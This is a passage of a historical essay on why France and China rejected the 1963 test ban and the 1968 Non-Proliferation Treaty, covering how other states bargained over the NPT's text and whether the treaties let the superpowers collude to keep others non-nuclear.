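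China exploded its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964 and published its reasons the same day. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) repeated the charges of fraud and monopoly and cited American conduct as evidence. Since the treaty was signed in Moscow, the government said, the United States had held several dozen underground tests and continued making weapons, and American submarines with nuclear missiles were patrolling the Taiwan Strait. It said these circumstances left it no choice but to arm.

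It then argued that a Chinese bomb would make the world safer. The nuclear powers could threaten others because nobody could reply in kind: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." Once their opponents had the bomb too, the threats would lose their force and the nuclear powers would have more reason to agree to abolition, which was China's stated aim in building its own weapons.

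China pledged that it would "never at any time and under any circumstances" use nuclear weapons first. This was its answer to the objection that one more nuclear state means one more government that can start a nuclear war. A bomb reserved for retaliation can counter other countries' threats without adding a new one. The pledge made China's position more consistent than France's. De Gaulle had complained that none of the test ban's signatories renounced the use of nuclear weapons, but he did not renounce it either.

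The pledge also constrained China very little. China had just exploded its first device and could not sensibly attack a country with thousands, and nobody could verify a promise about future intentions. But neither superpower had made the same pledge, and Beijing kept to its wording. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024) still pairs the policy with a call for complete prohibition.

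In 1964 China again proposed a summit of all countries. Its 1963 proposal had included an end to all nuclear tests among the opening measures. This time the first step was only a promise by nuclear powers, and countries about to become nuclear powers, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear countries, nuclear-free zones or one another. China had just begun a test programme, and this promise would not interrupt it.

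Zhou explained the idea of the summit to Douglas Jay, a British minister, on 3 November. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Zhou Enlai's Discussion with British Minister* (1964), he said that nuclear weapons threaten everyone, so all states, large or small, should take part. He said that breaking the monopoly meant giving countries without the weapons a chance to speak. This is the best part of the Chinese case, because it holds whatever China's motives were. People in a country with no bomb could die in a nuclear war, and their government had no part in the talks in Moscow. China kept to the principle after it had its own bomb. In a later statement that the United Nations circulated, it denied that a few nuclear states had any right to call a conference and settle such questions without the majority.

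### "Thoroughly unequal": the attack on the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The General Assembly commended the NPT on 12 June 1968, and a People's Daily commentator replied the next day in an article that Peking Review (1968) ran in English. China was then in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against his opponents in the party, and the commentator promised that the people of the world would bury both superpowers along with their bombs. Despite the invective, the article makes a fairly precise case against the treaty.

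The commentator wrote that the United States and the Soviet Union could go on producing nuclear weapons and adding bases, without promising not to use those weapons against countries that had none. Those countries, in the commentator's account, lost the right to develop a bomb in self-defence and had to accept restrictions even on peaceful atomic energy. The commentator quoted an old saying that magistrates may burn down houses while the common people may not light a lamp, and called the text a "thoroughly unequal treaty". Chinese readers knew "unequal treaties" as the name for the agreements that foreign powers had forced on China in the nineteenth century.

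Most of this was accurate, though the commentator ignored the right to peaceful nuclear energy in Article IV. He also attacked the sponsors' offer of protection, which the Security Council was about to adopt. He wrote that the offer would turn other countries into "protectorates" and that a nuclear umbrella over India would help to encircle China.

But the commentator left out that the treaty counted China among its nuclear-weapon states, alongside the two "nuclear overlords" he was denouncing. Mentioning this would have made it hard to call the text part of an "anti-China plot". The 1963 argument, that the sponsors were tying China's hands, now applied instead to countries that had not tested in time, and he defended their right to build a bomb. He wrote that the superpowers' monopoly had been broken and "will certainly be broken again". Five years earlier China had wanted to ban all trade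 in nuclear weapons and designs as a first step towards abolition. The two positions are compatible only if no country has to give up the bomb until all of them do.

### Paris and Beijing

Soviet writers were quick to compare the two refusals. On 29 July 1963, before the Chinese statement appeared, Zhukov wrote in Pravda of his "astonishment" that responsible Chinese leaders were acting in concert with the French to defend nuclear testing. Time reported a blunter version, that the Chinese were borrowing their arguments from de Gaulle. This is doubtful, because the People's Daily had been attacking the Soviet change of position since 19 July, ten days before de Gaulle's press conference. Any arguments Beijing did borrow came from Kuznetsov and Khrushchev.

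Still, France and China shared more than their complaints about the test ban. Both governments offered to do without the bomb if the others destroyed theirs, and both had an ally that wanted them to leave nuclear weapons to someone else. A newspaper comment reprinted by Taiwan Today described China as the de Gaulle of the Communist camp, with an alternative proposal like his.

France and China proposed very different alternatives. France wanted to join the small group that made the decisions, while China objected to having such a group at all. De Gaulle wanted the four nuclear powers to meet, which in 1963 would have left China out, and Zhou wanted a meeting of every government in the world. Negotiators could at least have worked on the French plan because it included limited first steps and inspections, whereas China's plan was better suited to rallying public support.

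France and China also treated other countries differently. France abstained on the NPT without condemning it and promised to follow its rules. The Chinese press condemned the treaty, praised the countries that resisted it and gave no such promise. France stayed in the Atlantic alliance, even after it left NATO's military command in 1966, and argued with Washington as an ally. China was still formally allied with Moscow, but by 1963 Beijing was accusing the Soviet leaders of treason to socialism.

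On 27 January 1964 France and China announced that they were establishing diplomatic relations. The United States still recognised Taipei, so this was another act of French independence. It also gave Beijing an opening to the West just as its alliance with the Soviet Union was failing, but it did not lead to a common nuclear policy.

### Was the abolition plan meant?

China had been working on the bomb for years when Zhou sent out the plan. In June 1958 Mao had told his military commission that China would make atom bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, and that ten years would be enough. That August the party leadership approved a nuclear policy that put military use first. After the Soviet letter of 1959, the responsible ministry aimed to have bombs in stock within eight years.

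China had also supported disarmament in public for years while it pursued the bomb. The Wilson Center's *Sino-Soviet Nuclear Relations* describes Beijing as backing Soviet disarmament proposals in return for nuclear help. In private, Beijing was less forthcoming. The chief Soviet adviser in China recalled that Beijing did not reply when Moscow asked it in 1958 to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons. Asked about proliferation the next year, the Chinese said curtly that they expected the equipment they had been promised.

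Sinha, the Indian official, concluded that the 1963 plan was a tactic to defeat the test ban and to justify a Chinese bomb in advance. He was writing soon after India's defeat in the border war and was hardly neutral, but he quotes Chinese texts that support him. In a letter to Moscow on 14 June 1963, the Chinese party said that proposals for general disarmament were necessary "to expose and combat the imperialists' arms expansion". It thought that pressure might force the imperialists into some agreement, but called it a deception to suggest that they would disarm voluntarily. In October Chen Yi gave Japanese journalists a motive that Francis Perrin would have recognised. Defence aside, he said, China wanted nuclear weapons because they were "a mark of a first-class power".

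Yet the plan would have suited China very well if other countries had accepted it. China had no nuclear weapons in 1963, so it would have given up only a programme, while the United States would have given up its whole arsenal and its bases in Japan and South Korea. Chinese leaders did not have to be idealists to want that. It is therefore wrong to call them insincere, if that means they proposed something they would have hated to get.

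A better test is whether China would give something up to get part of what it asked for. In June 1966 the People's Daily disclosed that an American ambassador had asked, in connection with the test ban, whether China would consider a mutual promise not to use nuclear weapons first. NZPA's *Limited Test Ban* reported that the newspaper called this "a fraud" to draw China into the treaty, and said that China would not join it or attend any disarmament conference. The American terms are not clear from this account, but a mutual pledge was close to the first step that China had proposed in 1964, and in return China would have had to stop testing in the atmosphere. China refused, just as de Gaulle refused to trade control of his weapons for American data. Its leaders probably did want a world without nuclear weapons, but they were not prepared to delay their own bomb to get there.

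## The case for joining: the sponsors and the states that bargained

By September 1963 more than 90 states had signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, most of them with no more say in its wording than China. Pakistan, for example, had told Beijing that it would sign despite its doubts. When the United States and the Soviet Union presented the NPT four years later, several governments with complaints like those of France and China worked to change the text.

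### The sponsors' arguments

Fallout gave the sponsors their best argument for the test ban. It drifts across borders, so a state that tests in the open air endangers people who never agreed to the risk. The Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963), issued on 21 September, cited scientists who believed that each new series of atmospheric tests threatened the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. That figure is hard to check, but according to the National Security Archive (2003), a 2001 study by American health agencies tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths. French officials had replied only that their own tests would be safe, and Beijing mostly talked about the nuclear monopoly.

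The sponsors also argued that each new nuclear state made war more likely. On 21 March 1963 Kennedy told reporters that 15, 20 or even 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, which he called "the greatest possible danger and hazard". One country's bomb could also lead to another's. In May 1964 officials at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which negotiated the NPT for Washington, warned that if India, Israel or Sweden started making bombs, West Germany would feel it had accepted second-class status by settling for a share in a NATO force. The warning appears in the agency's once-secret history of the Johnson years.

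The Soviet party used Marxist terms to argue to its Chinese comrades that nuclear weapons did not become safer in the right hands. In a letter of 14 July 1963, quoted in *Moscow and Arms Control* (Clemens, 1965), it wrote that "the atomic bomb does not adhere to the class principle," meaning that a socialist bomb would kill workers as well as capitalists.

Kennedy's forecast did not come true. Fewer than ten countries had the bomb by the end of the 1970s, though that alone does not show that the treaty stopped the others.

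None of the sponsors claimed that the test ban was complete. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, argued that the United States would run a greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Soviet Government said that banning all tests would have been better, and destroying all nuclear weapons better still, but that stopping some tests made both easier to achieve. It reminded Beijing that Mao had signed a manifesto in 1957 calling for an end to nuclear testing "as a first step". This was awkward for China, which now called a separate test ban a fraud, though the manifesto had asked for an end to all tests and the Moscow treaty still allowed underground ones.

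The Soviet case was weaker on fairness. Moscow claimed that the treaty put "identical obligations" on every party and so gave nobody a military advantage. Yet in the same passage it boasted that Soviet strength lay in weapons that did not depend on underground testing, and that it led in them. This supports the French complaint that a ban on atmospheric tests hindered experienced testers much less than newcomers.

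### Moscow's reply to Beijing

China issued statements on 31 July and 15 August 1963. Moscow answered the first on 3 August and the second, at length, on 21 August. Beijing had objected that the United States could still test underground and add to its stockpile. The Soviet government replied that Washington had been free to do both before the treaty, and that Moscow kept the same freedom. This was a fair answer to the charge that the treaty had made underground testing and stockpiling legal.

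It then told the Chinese that a bomb would do them little good. Two or three bombs "would not mean a solution of the question" for China, it said, but would cause "a great exhaustion of the Chinese economy" (translated in N.Z.P.A.-Reuter, *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*). It also argued that the imperialists would aim more bombs at China, that China's leaders would feel no safer "sitting on their own bomb", and that China should spend the money on economic development and the welfare of its people. The American intelligence official Hughes (1963), who quotes these arguments in *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition of a Nuclear-Weapons Capability*, considered them propaganda meant for an audience beyond China's leaders, but thought they contained a good deal of truth.

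The Soviets underestimated how quickly China could build nuclear weapons. In July 1963, Khrushchev said privately that he doubted China would set off a bomb within a year or two. China did so fifteen months later, and tested a thermonuclear device in June 1967.

The advice also depended on Soviet protection. Moscow said another socialist nuclear state would add nothing to the socialist camp's defence, provided the camp was "regarded as a single whole". Hughes read this as a hint that Moscow might withdraw its protection. If Chinese leaders read it the same way, it gave them another reason to build a bomb.

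Moscow's better argument was that it could not oppose a West German bomb while supplying China with one. This was a good reason for refusing to help an ally, because a rule against spreading nuclear weapons does little if each power exempts its friends. Hughes noted that the argument was hard to reconcile with Moscow's habit of dismissing the British and French forces as unimportant. But the two positions may be compatible, since a force too small to make a country a great power could still be large enough to start a war.

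### West Germany's complaint and its signature

West Germany signed the test ban in August 1963, but the NPT imposed far greater obligations. American and Soviet negotiators tentatively agreed on the basic prohibitions in December 1966. Washington had told its allies about the talks without consulting them on the wording. Early in 1967 Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger, whose government relied on American protection, repeated the condominium charge, publicly accusing the two superpowers of "atomic complicity". He also made personal attacks on William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency. In April he called the treaty "one of the great test cases of the solidity of the alliance".

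The Germans wanted to know whether the treaty would interfere with NATO's nuclear arrangements, prevent a united Europe from having nuclear weapons, or hold back their civil nuclear industry. After months of talks, the Americans gave them written interpretations of the treaty. Allies could go on planning nuclear defence together and keep American weapons on their soil. A future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members if it controlled its own defence and foreign policy. On 28 April 1967, Foster gave the interpretations to Alexei Roshchin, the Soviet co-chairman at Geneva, and warned him that Soviet opposition would cause serious problems. Roshchin made no comment, which was about the best response Bonn could expect.

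Inspection took longer to settle. West Germany, Italy, France and the Benelux countries already belonged to Euratom, which inspected its members' civil plants. Moscow dismissed this as allies inspecting one another and wanted the IAEA to do it instead. The Germans and Italians feared that IAEA inspectors would steal industrial secrets and that the treaty would break up Euratom. They also feared that France, as a nuclear-weapon state, would escape the controls and gain a commercial advantage. The final text requires IAEA safeguards but lets states negotiate the arrangements as a group, so Euratom could deal with the IAEA on its members' behalf.

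West Germany had no seat on the Geneva committee, but it had influence because both superpowers wanted its signature. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Roshchin told Foster that the Soviet Union would put off ratifying the treaty until West Germany had ratified. Moscow eventually settled for less, agreeing to ratify on 24 November 1969, four days before West Germany signed. Willy Brandt, who as foreign minister had taken a milder line than Kiesinger, had become chancellor that October.

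### What changed between August 1967 and the final text

The identical drafts of 24 August 1967 left the safeguards article blank. Members of the Geneva committee and governments outside it then proposed what the American agency called an "avalanche" of amendments. The table shows the main changes.

| Subject | Drafts of August 1967 | Final text of 1968 | States that pressed for a change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
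| Safeguards | Blank | IAEA safeguards, with group agreements allowed | West Germany, Italy and other Euratom members |
| Peaceful nuclear energy | A right to share information and contribute to development | Also a duty on states able to help to cooperate in doing so | Mexico |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | A promise in the preamble | A separate article on sharing the benefits | Mexico |
| Disarmament | A declaration of intent in the preamble | A duty to negotiate in good faith | Mexico, then Sweden |
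| Regional nuclear-free zones | A mention in the preamble | A separate article | Mexico |
| Review conferences | One, after five years | More at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Japan, Sweden |
| Duration | Unlimited | A conference after 25 years decides on extension | Italy, West Germany, Japan |
| Amendments | Could bind states that had not ratified them | Bind only states that ratify them | Romania, Brazil and others |

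The disarmament article shows that a state could win a concession and still lose much of what it had asked for. On 19 September Mexico proposed that "each nuclear-weapon State" negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a list of measures, including a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons and the liquidation of existing stockpiles. Roshchin and Adrian Fisher, Foster's deputy, soon agreed that the article should not name specific measures. The United States then changed "each nuclear-weapon State" to "each of the Parties", which extended the duty to countries without nuclear weapons.

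The Americans also wanted future agreements to be "verifiable". Roshchin objected, so the two sides replaced both that word and "agreements" with "effective measures". In early 1968 Sweden persuaded them to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly. The treaty has a disarmament article because Mexico asked for one, but the sponsors made it vague.

Italy led the effort to limit the treaty's duration. In August 1967 its ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent promise by non-nuclear states would place them politically below the nuclear powers. Italy wanted a renewable 15-year term, but Rusk replied that the Soviets would probably not accept less than 25 years. In October Italy formally proposed that the treaty run for "X years" and then renew automatically for every party that had not given notice. In December the Americans offered Moscow a version in which any state could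 leave after a conference in the twenty-fifth year. Moscow accepted the conference but removed the right to leave. Italy thus got a fixed term without a guaranteed exit at its end, and in 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

Japan, another country outside the Geneva committee, asked for a review conference every five years. The Soviets refused at first because they thought regular reviews would contradict the idea of a permanent treaty. They later accepted a Swedish compromise under which a majority of parties could call a conference. Britain won a smaller change that let these conferences examine the preamble, including its disarmament aims, as well as the treaty's articles.

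Some of the bargaining came very late. On 13 May 1968 the American and Soviet delegations in New York counted only 60 to 80 supporters for their resolution among the 124 members of the General Assembly. They decided to seek "cosmetic changes" that would win votes without affecting the substance. Mexico wanted more, but Washington feared that accepting any amendment would lead to many more. When Fisher made this case, Chile's representative accused him of making "arguments of authority". Mexico agreed not to submit its amendments formally, and on 23 May the sponsors accepted revised versions of several of them, along with some Yugoslav suggestions. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* describes the American effort to head off the Mexican amendments as partly unsuccessful.

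None of this changed the division between states that could have the bomb and states that could not. The sponsors refused to reopen Articles I and II. Brazil wanted non-nuclear states to be allowed to develop their own nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes such as excavation, but the sponsors refused because such a device would also work as a weapon. The Mexican negotiator García Robles (1968) wrote in *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles* that Brazil and Argentina recognised the treaty's value but would not support it while it banned these explosives. Romania failed to get a five-year target for disarmament measures. Italy proposed that the nuclear powers sell nuclear material cheaply to other states and pay part of the proceeds into a United Nations fund, an idea American diplomats privately called a "bribe".

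The negotiations could also be humiliating for the other delegations. In November 1967 the Soviet Union held back amendments the co-chairmen had already agreed on, because it wanted to settle safeguards first. The Romanian delegate complained that there had been no dialogue at all, and Sweden privately told the Americans that the non-aligned delegations agreed with him. Foster told Roshchin that their two countries could well agree on a perfect treaty, but they needed other states to accept it.

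British records give another reason not to exaggerate what the smaller states achieved. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* remarks on how little attention negotiators paid to peaceful uses and disarmament compared with NATO's nuclear arrangements and inspection. The American files show a good deal of haggling over peaceful uses and disarmament, but much of it was about how to promise less. Even so, states that wanted disarmament gained a treaty article on the subject and a series of conferences where they could ask the nuclear powers what they had done about it.

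### India's refusal

India had sat on the Geneva committee from the start. Its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, told the committee that every party, including those that already had nuclear weapons, should promise not to make them and should accept inspections. He objected that the draft allowed nuclear powers to help one another and to station weapons abroad. India also wanted an end to the production of material for bombs and the right to make peaceful nuclear explosives. Many of these positions resembled Beijing's, but India proposed changes to the draft while Beijing only denounced it. The sponsors accepted none of India's demands.

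India's other problem was China, which had defeated it in a war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. In the spring of 1967 an Indian envoy, L. K. Jha, discussed security guarantees with Moscow, Washington and London. Foreign Minister M. C. Chagla told Foster that an attack could destroy India while the United Nations was still discussing what to do. He thought only the certainty of instant retaliation would deter China. Foster said the United States would have constitutional difficulties with such a promise. Rusk was franker in June, when he told the Soviet foreign minister that he did not want a nuclear war with the Soviet Union just to get India's signature. The Security Council's resolution of June 1968 did not promise instant retaliation either.

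In February 1968 Washington tried what its officials called a "hard-sell", expecting India to sign the treaty once it saw that it was isolated. On 18 April an Indian cabinet committee decided against signing the treaty in its existing form. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the decision to domestic politics. Politics surely played a part, but the agency's own account suggests a simpler reason, that India had asked for security and equal obligations and received neither.

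India's refusal carries more weight as a protest against inequality than France's or China's, because India had spent years trying to improve the treaty and would have had to join as a non-nuclear state, while France and China would have kept their bombs. India's failure to get the changes it sought also shows the limits of bargaining. Mexico and Italy won changes that the sponsors could accept, whereas India wanted rules that bound the sponsors too.

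### No clause from Paris or Beijing

None of the changes in the table came from France or China. France came closest to contributing in the safeguards article. In 1966 it had refused to let the IAEA run its own inspections alongside Euratom's on Euratom territory, and the final text made room for Euratom. But Euratom's other five members drew up the negotiating principles in October 1967. Couve de Murville had told the Americans that France would take no part because it would not sign, and French delegates also stayed out of NATO's discussions of the treaty. France mattered mainly as a possible obstacle, because American officials feared that it would block an agreement between Euratom and the IAEA.

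Two parts of the NPT resemble China's plan of 1963, which had called for nuclear-free zones and a ban on trade in nuclear weapons, but neither came from Beijing. Ireland had proposed the 1961 General Assembly resolution that called for a ban on transferring nuclear weapons. Mexico asked for the article on zones in 1967, the year Latin American states signed a treaty creating one. In 1966 Washington said it was willing to join a group exploring a world disarmament conference, but China turned down the chance to talk, citing the war in Vietnam.

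By then the sponsors had long stopped counting on France or China to sign. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, said in September 1963 that an agreement would be worth having without them. The American agency advised in 1964 against requiring China to join, because China would almost certainly refuse and make a treaty impossible. West Germany could get concessions because it might still sign. France had announced early that it would not, so it had little to trade. It also had little to ask for, because the treaty already recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state.

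France could have taken its seat at Geneva whenever it liked. China's position was harder because it had no seat. Japan and West Germany had none either, but their American ally could press their case. Neutral Switzerland, with neither a seat nor such an ally, asked the co-chairmen in writing for a limited treaty term and a security guarantee, and never received a formal reply. China was on bad terms with both the United States and the Soviet Union and might have done no better.

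## Did the treaties serve to keep two powers dominant?

The bargaining of 1967 and 1968 changed much of the NPT, but the line between nuclear and non-nuclear states stayed where Washington and Moscow had drawn it. They would have insisted on that line whether they were protecting their lead or simply feared a world with 20 nuclear states. American records from 1963 show fairly clearly what Washington wanted and give some idea of what Moscow wanted.

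### Kennedy's approach to Khrushchev

Kennedy wanted to stop the Chinese bomb and hoped the Soviet Union would help. In January 1963 Averell Harriman, who led the American side in Moscow that summer, wrote to him that cooperation with the Soviets might "compel China to stop nuclear development". Harriman thought a shared fear of a nuclear-armed Germany could hold the partnership together. According to Burr and Richelson (2001), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways of making China accept a test ban that April, from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attacks on its weapons plants. The Chiefs preferred to act with Moscow, but admitted that even force might not work. Burr and Richelson also report that in May McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested a private exchange on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly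 Dobrynin. Dobrynin rejected the idea and objected to American plans for a NATO nuclear force.

On 21 June William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency, told a White House meeting that the United States and the Soviet Union together could handle China "even if it required an accidental drop on their facilities". The State Department omitted this remark from its published record. Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) quotes it from the diary of Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission.

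On 15 July Kennedy cabled Harriman in Moscow, wanting to know what Khrushchev thought about limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development, and whether he would take action himself or accept American action. Three days later Harriman reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that he had raised China whenever he could with Khrushchev and Foreign Minister Gromyko, "so far without anything to show for it". He kept trying, but Khrushchev would not even admit to being worried and said that a China with nuclear weapons would be "more restrained".

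Khrushchev could hardly have said much else. A Chinese delegation was in Moscow that month for bitter talks with the Soviet party, and he could not risk being caught discussing an attack on a communist country with the Americans. Beijing was already suspicious. On 22 July, a week after Kennedy sent his cable, China's official news agency accused Washington of going "all out to woo Soviet co-operation" against the Chinese bomb, the New Zealand Press Association reported.

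Harriman came to suspect that Khrushchev had a milder plan to collect as many signatures as possible and leave China isolated. Yuri Zhukov of Pravda more or less confirmed this, telling him that "all 130 countries" should join and that poorer states, especially in Africa, would then put great pressure on Beijing. Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would be a way to call China to account after its first test. Harriman thought his theory too vague to act on, but some Americans had similar hopes. The State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) notes that Senator John Pastore supported the treaty partly because it might give the Chinese a "moral inhibition" about testing.

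Beijing was therefore right that both governments meant to use the treaty against it, but they had no joint plan to stop its programme, because Moscow declined to discuss one. Wang (2020) argues that Kennedy wanted to exploit the Sino-Soviet quarrel more than deepen it, since he needed Moscow to have some influence left in Beijing. Moscow had very little. Washington tried again in September 1964, when President Johnson's advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack but saw possibilities in joint action with Moscow. Bundy met Dobrynin once more, but no joint action followed. According to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson's longer study, Johnson and his advisers concluded that the United States could live with a nuclear China and that a confrontation just before an election might be unwise.

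There is even less evidence that the two powers shared a purpose against France. The Soviet draft of the test ban named France as an original signatory, and Khrushchev agreed to leave it out only after Harriman accepted that France should join later, according to the State Department. Kennedy offered de Gaulle technical help. In February 1963 Kennedy's disarmament agency had even discussed a withdrawal clause that would take effect after two or three years, which would let the French "finish testing before the Chinese really got started", as Burr and Montford recount. Washington wanted to stop China but was willing to make allowances for France. The charge that the two powers shared an intention to hold third states down therefore fails, although China had good reason to make it.

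### What the underground exemption was worth

When the three powers signed the test ban on 5 August 1963, the United States had set off about 330 nuclear explosions and China none.

| State | In the air, in space or under water | Underground | Total by 5 August 1963 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 217 | about 110 | about 330 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 221 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 23 |
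| France | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| China | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The American figures include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

A long test record is useful because designers cannot work out everything about a bomb on paper. Each explosion lets them check their calculations against measurements, and after enough tests they can predict fairly well how a modified design will behave. In November 1958 the physicist Hans Bethe told the acting secretary of state that the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in understanding the inner workings of its weapons. It already had bombs of "every type in every yield". The United States conducted more than a hundred further tests before the treaty.

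Underground testing let the experienced powers build on what they already knew. A newcomer testing underground would face higher costs and have particular trouble with the hydrogen bomb, because large explosions are hard to contain there. It would also lack its own measurements of its weapons' effects in the open air, such as blast and fallout, which the older powers had been recording for years.

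France began testing underground in November 1961, inside a mountain in the Algerian Sahara. During its second underground test, in May 1962, radioactive material burst out of the mountain and contaminated many of the people watching, including Pierre Messmer, the armed forces minister, and Gaston Palewski, the minister responsible for atomic energy. So France could test underground, but not yet reliably, and not at the yields it wanted for a hydrogen bomb.

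American officials saw that a test ban limited to the atmosphere would favour the United States. In 1962 Defence Secretary McNamara advised Kennedy that it would let the United States go on testing underground without worrying about Soviet cheating. When the chairman of the Joint Chiefs questioned the idea in July 1963, Kennedy told him that "such a ban is to the advantage of the U.S." The Chiefs supported the ban in August on four conditions, including an "aggressive" programme of underground tests.

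The Partial Test Ban Treaty moved American and Soviet testing underground without slowing it down. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* puts the final totals at 1,032 American explosions and 715 Soviet ones. About 700 of the American tests and 494 of the Soviet tests came after the treaty, all of them underground. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* dates the last Soviet test to October 1990 and the last American one to September 1992. The United States therefore averaged about 24 tests a year under the ban, up from 18 before it, and the Soviet Union averaged about 18, slightly more than before.

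Yet American officials who talked about this advantage mostly had the Soviet Union in mind. McNamara assured the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that under the treaty Moscow could never catch up with American nuclear technology. The Joint Chiefs worried that Moscow was ahead in very large bombs. Each side hoped to keep a lead over the other, and partners in a condominium would not be expected to think that way.

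The exemption for underground tests also helped newcomers in one respect. In 1959 the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had opposed such an exemption because it would give aspiring nuclear powers a loophole. A complete ban would have stopped France after eight tests and China before its first, while the United States and the Soviet Union would have kept what they had learned from hundreds. French and Chinese critics complained that underground tests could continue, but banning those tests without abolishing existing weapons would have hurt their countries more.

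The test ban favoured the two powers over any newcomer that joined, compared with having no treaty. France and China avoided most of that disadvantage by staying out and testing in the atmosphere.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The NPT offers stronger support for the charge that the treaties benefited both superpowers. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, two American political scientists, developed a formal version of this argument in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Scholars had usually explained the treaty either as a cartel, in which the superpowers imposed unequal rules on everyone else, or as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up the bomb in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman argue that the cartel and the bargain depended on each other.

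Their model assumes that most states would rather go without nuclear weapons than live in a world where many countries have them. A few want the bomb whatever others do. A superpower can force them to go without it, but only at some loss to itself. The model also assumes that a superpower can gain by letting a favoured ally arm, though a nuclear-armed ally may become harder to control.

If nobody restrains the few determined states, their neighbours have less reason to hold back, and the bargain begins to fail. But a superpower will lose ground if it polices its own allies while its rival arms others, so each needs to know that the other will do its share. If coercing one state takes resources worth *c*, and *n* states need coercing, a superpower will do it only while *n* × *c* is less than what it gains from stopping the spread. The arrangement therefore works only if *n* is small, so most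 states have to comply willingly.

This also explains why the treaty came so late. In the 1950s each superpower still saw advantages in what Coe and Vaynman call "selective proliferation" to its clients. The Soviet Union helped China, and the United States helped Britain. Then France and China built their own bombs and became much more troublesome allies, and the superpowers began to worry more about how nuclear weapons affected their alliances. If Coe and Vaynman are right, de Gaulle and Mao helped bring about the treaty, even though both denounced it.

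Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached an understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of certain states, as the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich explains in her review in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) is more favorable. It credits superpower cooperation with underpinning the whole regime and calls for the United States, Russia and China to revive it.

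The evidence for collusion comes from the negotiation of the NPT and from what the superpowers did afterwards. They pressed reluctant states to join, reacted to suspicious nuclear activity and offered no support to governments that wanted the bomb. Coe and Vaynman also assembled a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join the treaty or broke its rules, and it supported the model's predictions. They conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Earlier studies had doubted this. In another H-Diplo/ISSF review forum, Coe later criticised the political scientist Nicholas Miller for neglecting the Soviet part in this history.

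Other records fit the argument well. In August 1962 Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Dobrynin that their countries might disagree about which new nuclear states would be most dangerous, but that both would be better off if no new state developed the weapons. In August 1977 Moscow warned Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American intelligence confirmed the warning, and the United States and several of its allies, including France, pressed South Africa to stop.

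The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer, accepts that the superpowers colluded once they had agreed on Article I, but he doubts that French and Chinese disobedience was the cause. He argues that once Soviet missiles could reach the United States, both powers needed to make Europe more stable, and the most dangerous question was whether West Germany would get the bomb. He cites a Soviet diplomat at the United Nations who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Moscow refrained from criticising it. West Germany had already signed the treaty, and a nuclear India might help to balance China.

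Nuti is more convincing on Soviet motives. Khrushchev's conversations with Harriman also suggest that China was not Moscow's main reason for wanting fewer nuclear states. India's nuclear test also fits the model poorly, since a superpower committed to stopping the spread of the bomb might be expected to protest when a country outside the treaty tested one. But neither objection disproves the mechanism. Two governments can work together to limit nuclear weapons while fearing different countries, and they may stop cooperating when it becomes inconvenient.

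The superpowers could race each other and still agree to keep everyone else out, which is what French officials had complained about. The arms race is therefore a weak answer to the charge of joint dominance, though a common one. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s, which rules out an arrangement between the superpowers to stop competing but does not show that the NPT was fair to other states.

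The NPT's treatment of France and China is a better answer to the charge that the treaties kept two powers dominant. Its sponsors gave nuclear-weapon status, with a veto over amendments, to two governments that were publicly attacking them. This was less generous than it sounds, because both countries had already tested weapons and a treaty that ignored this would have looked absurd. Whatever the sponsors' reasons, the NPT protected the position of five states rather than two. Even while France and China remained outside the treaty, they benefited whenever Germany, Japan or any other state stayed non-nuclear.

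So the charge of joint benefit holds when the five are compared with everyone else, but it is much weaker as a complaint by France and China about the two superpowers. If Coe and Vaynman are right that most states complied willingly, many countries outside the five also thought they were better off with the treaty than without it.

### The 1973 agreement and the charge of joint rule

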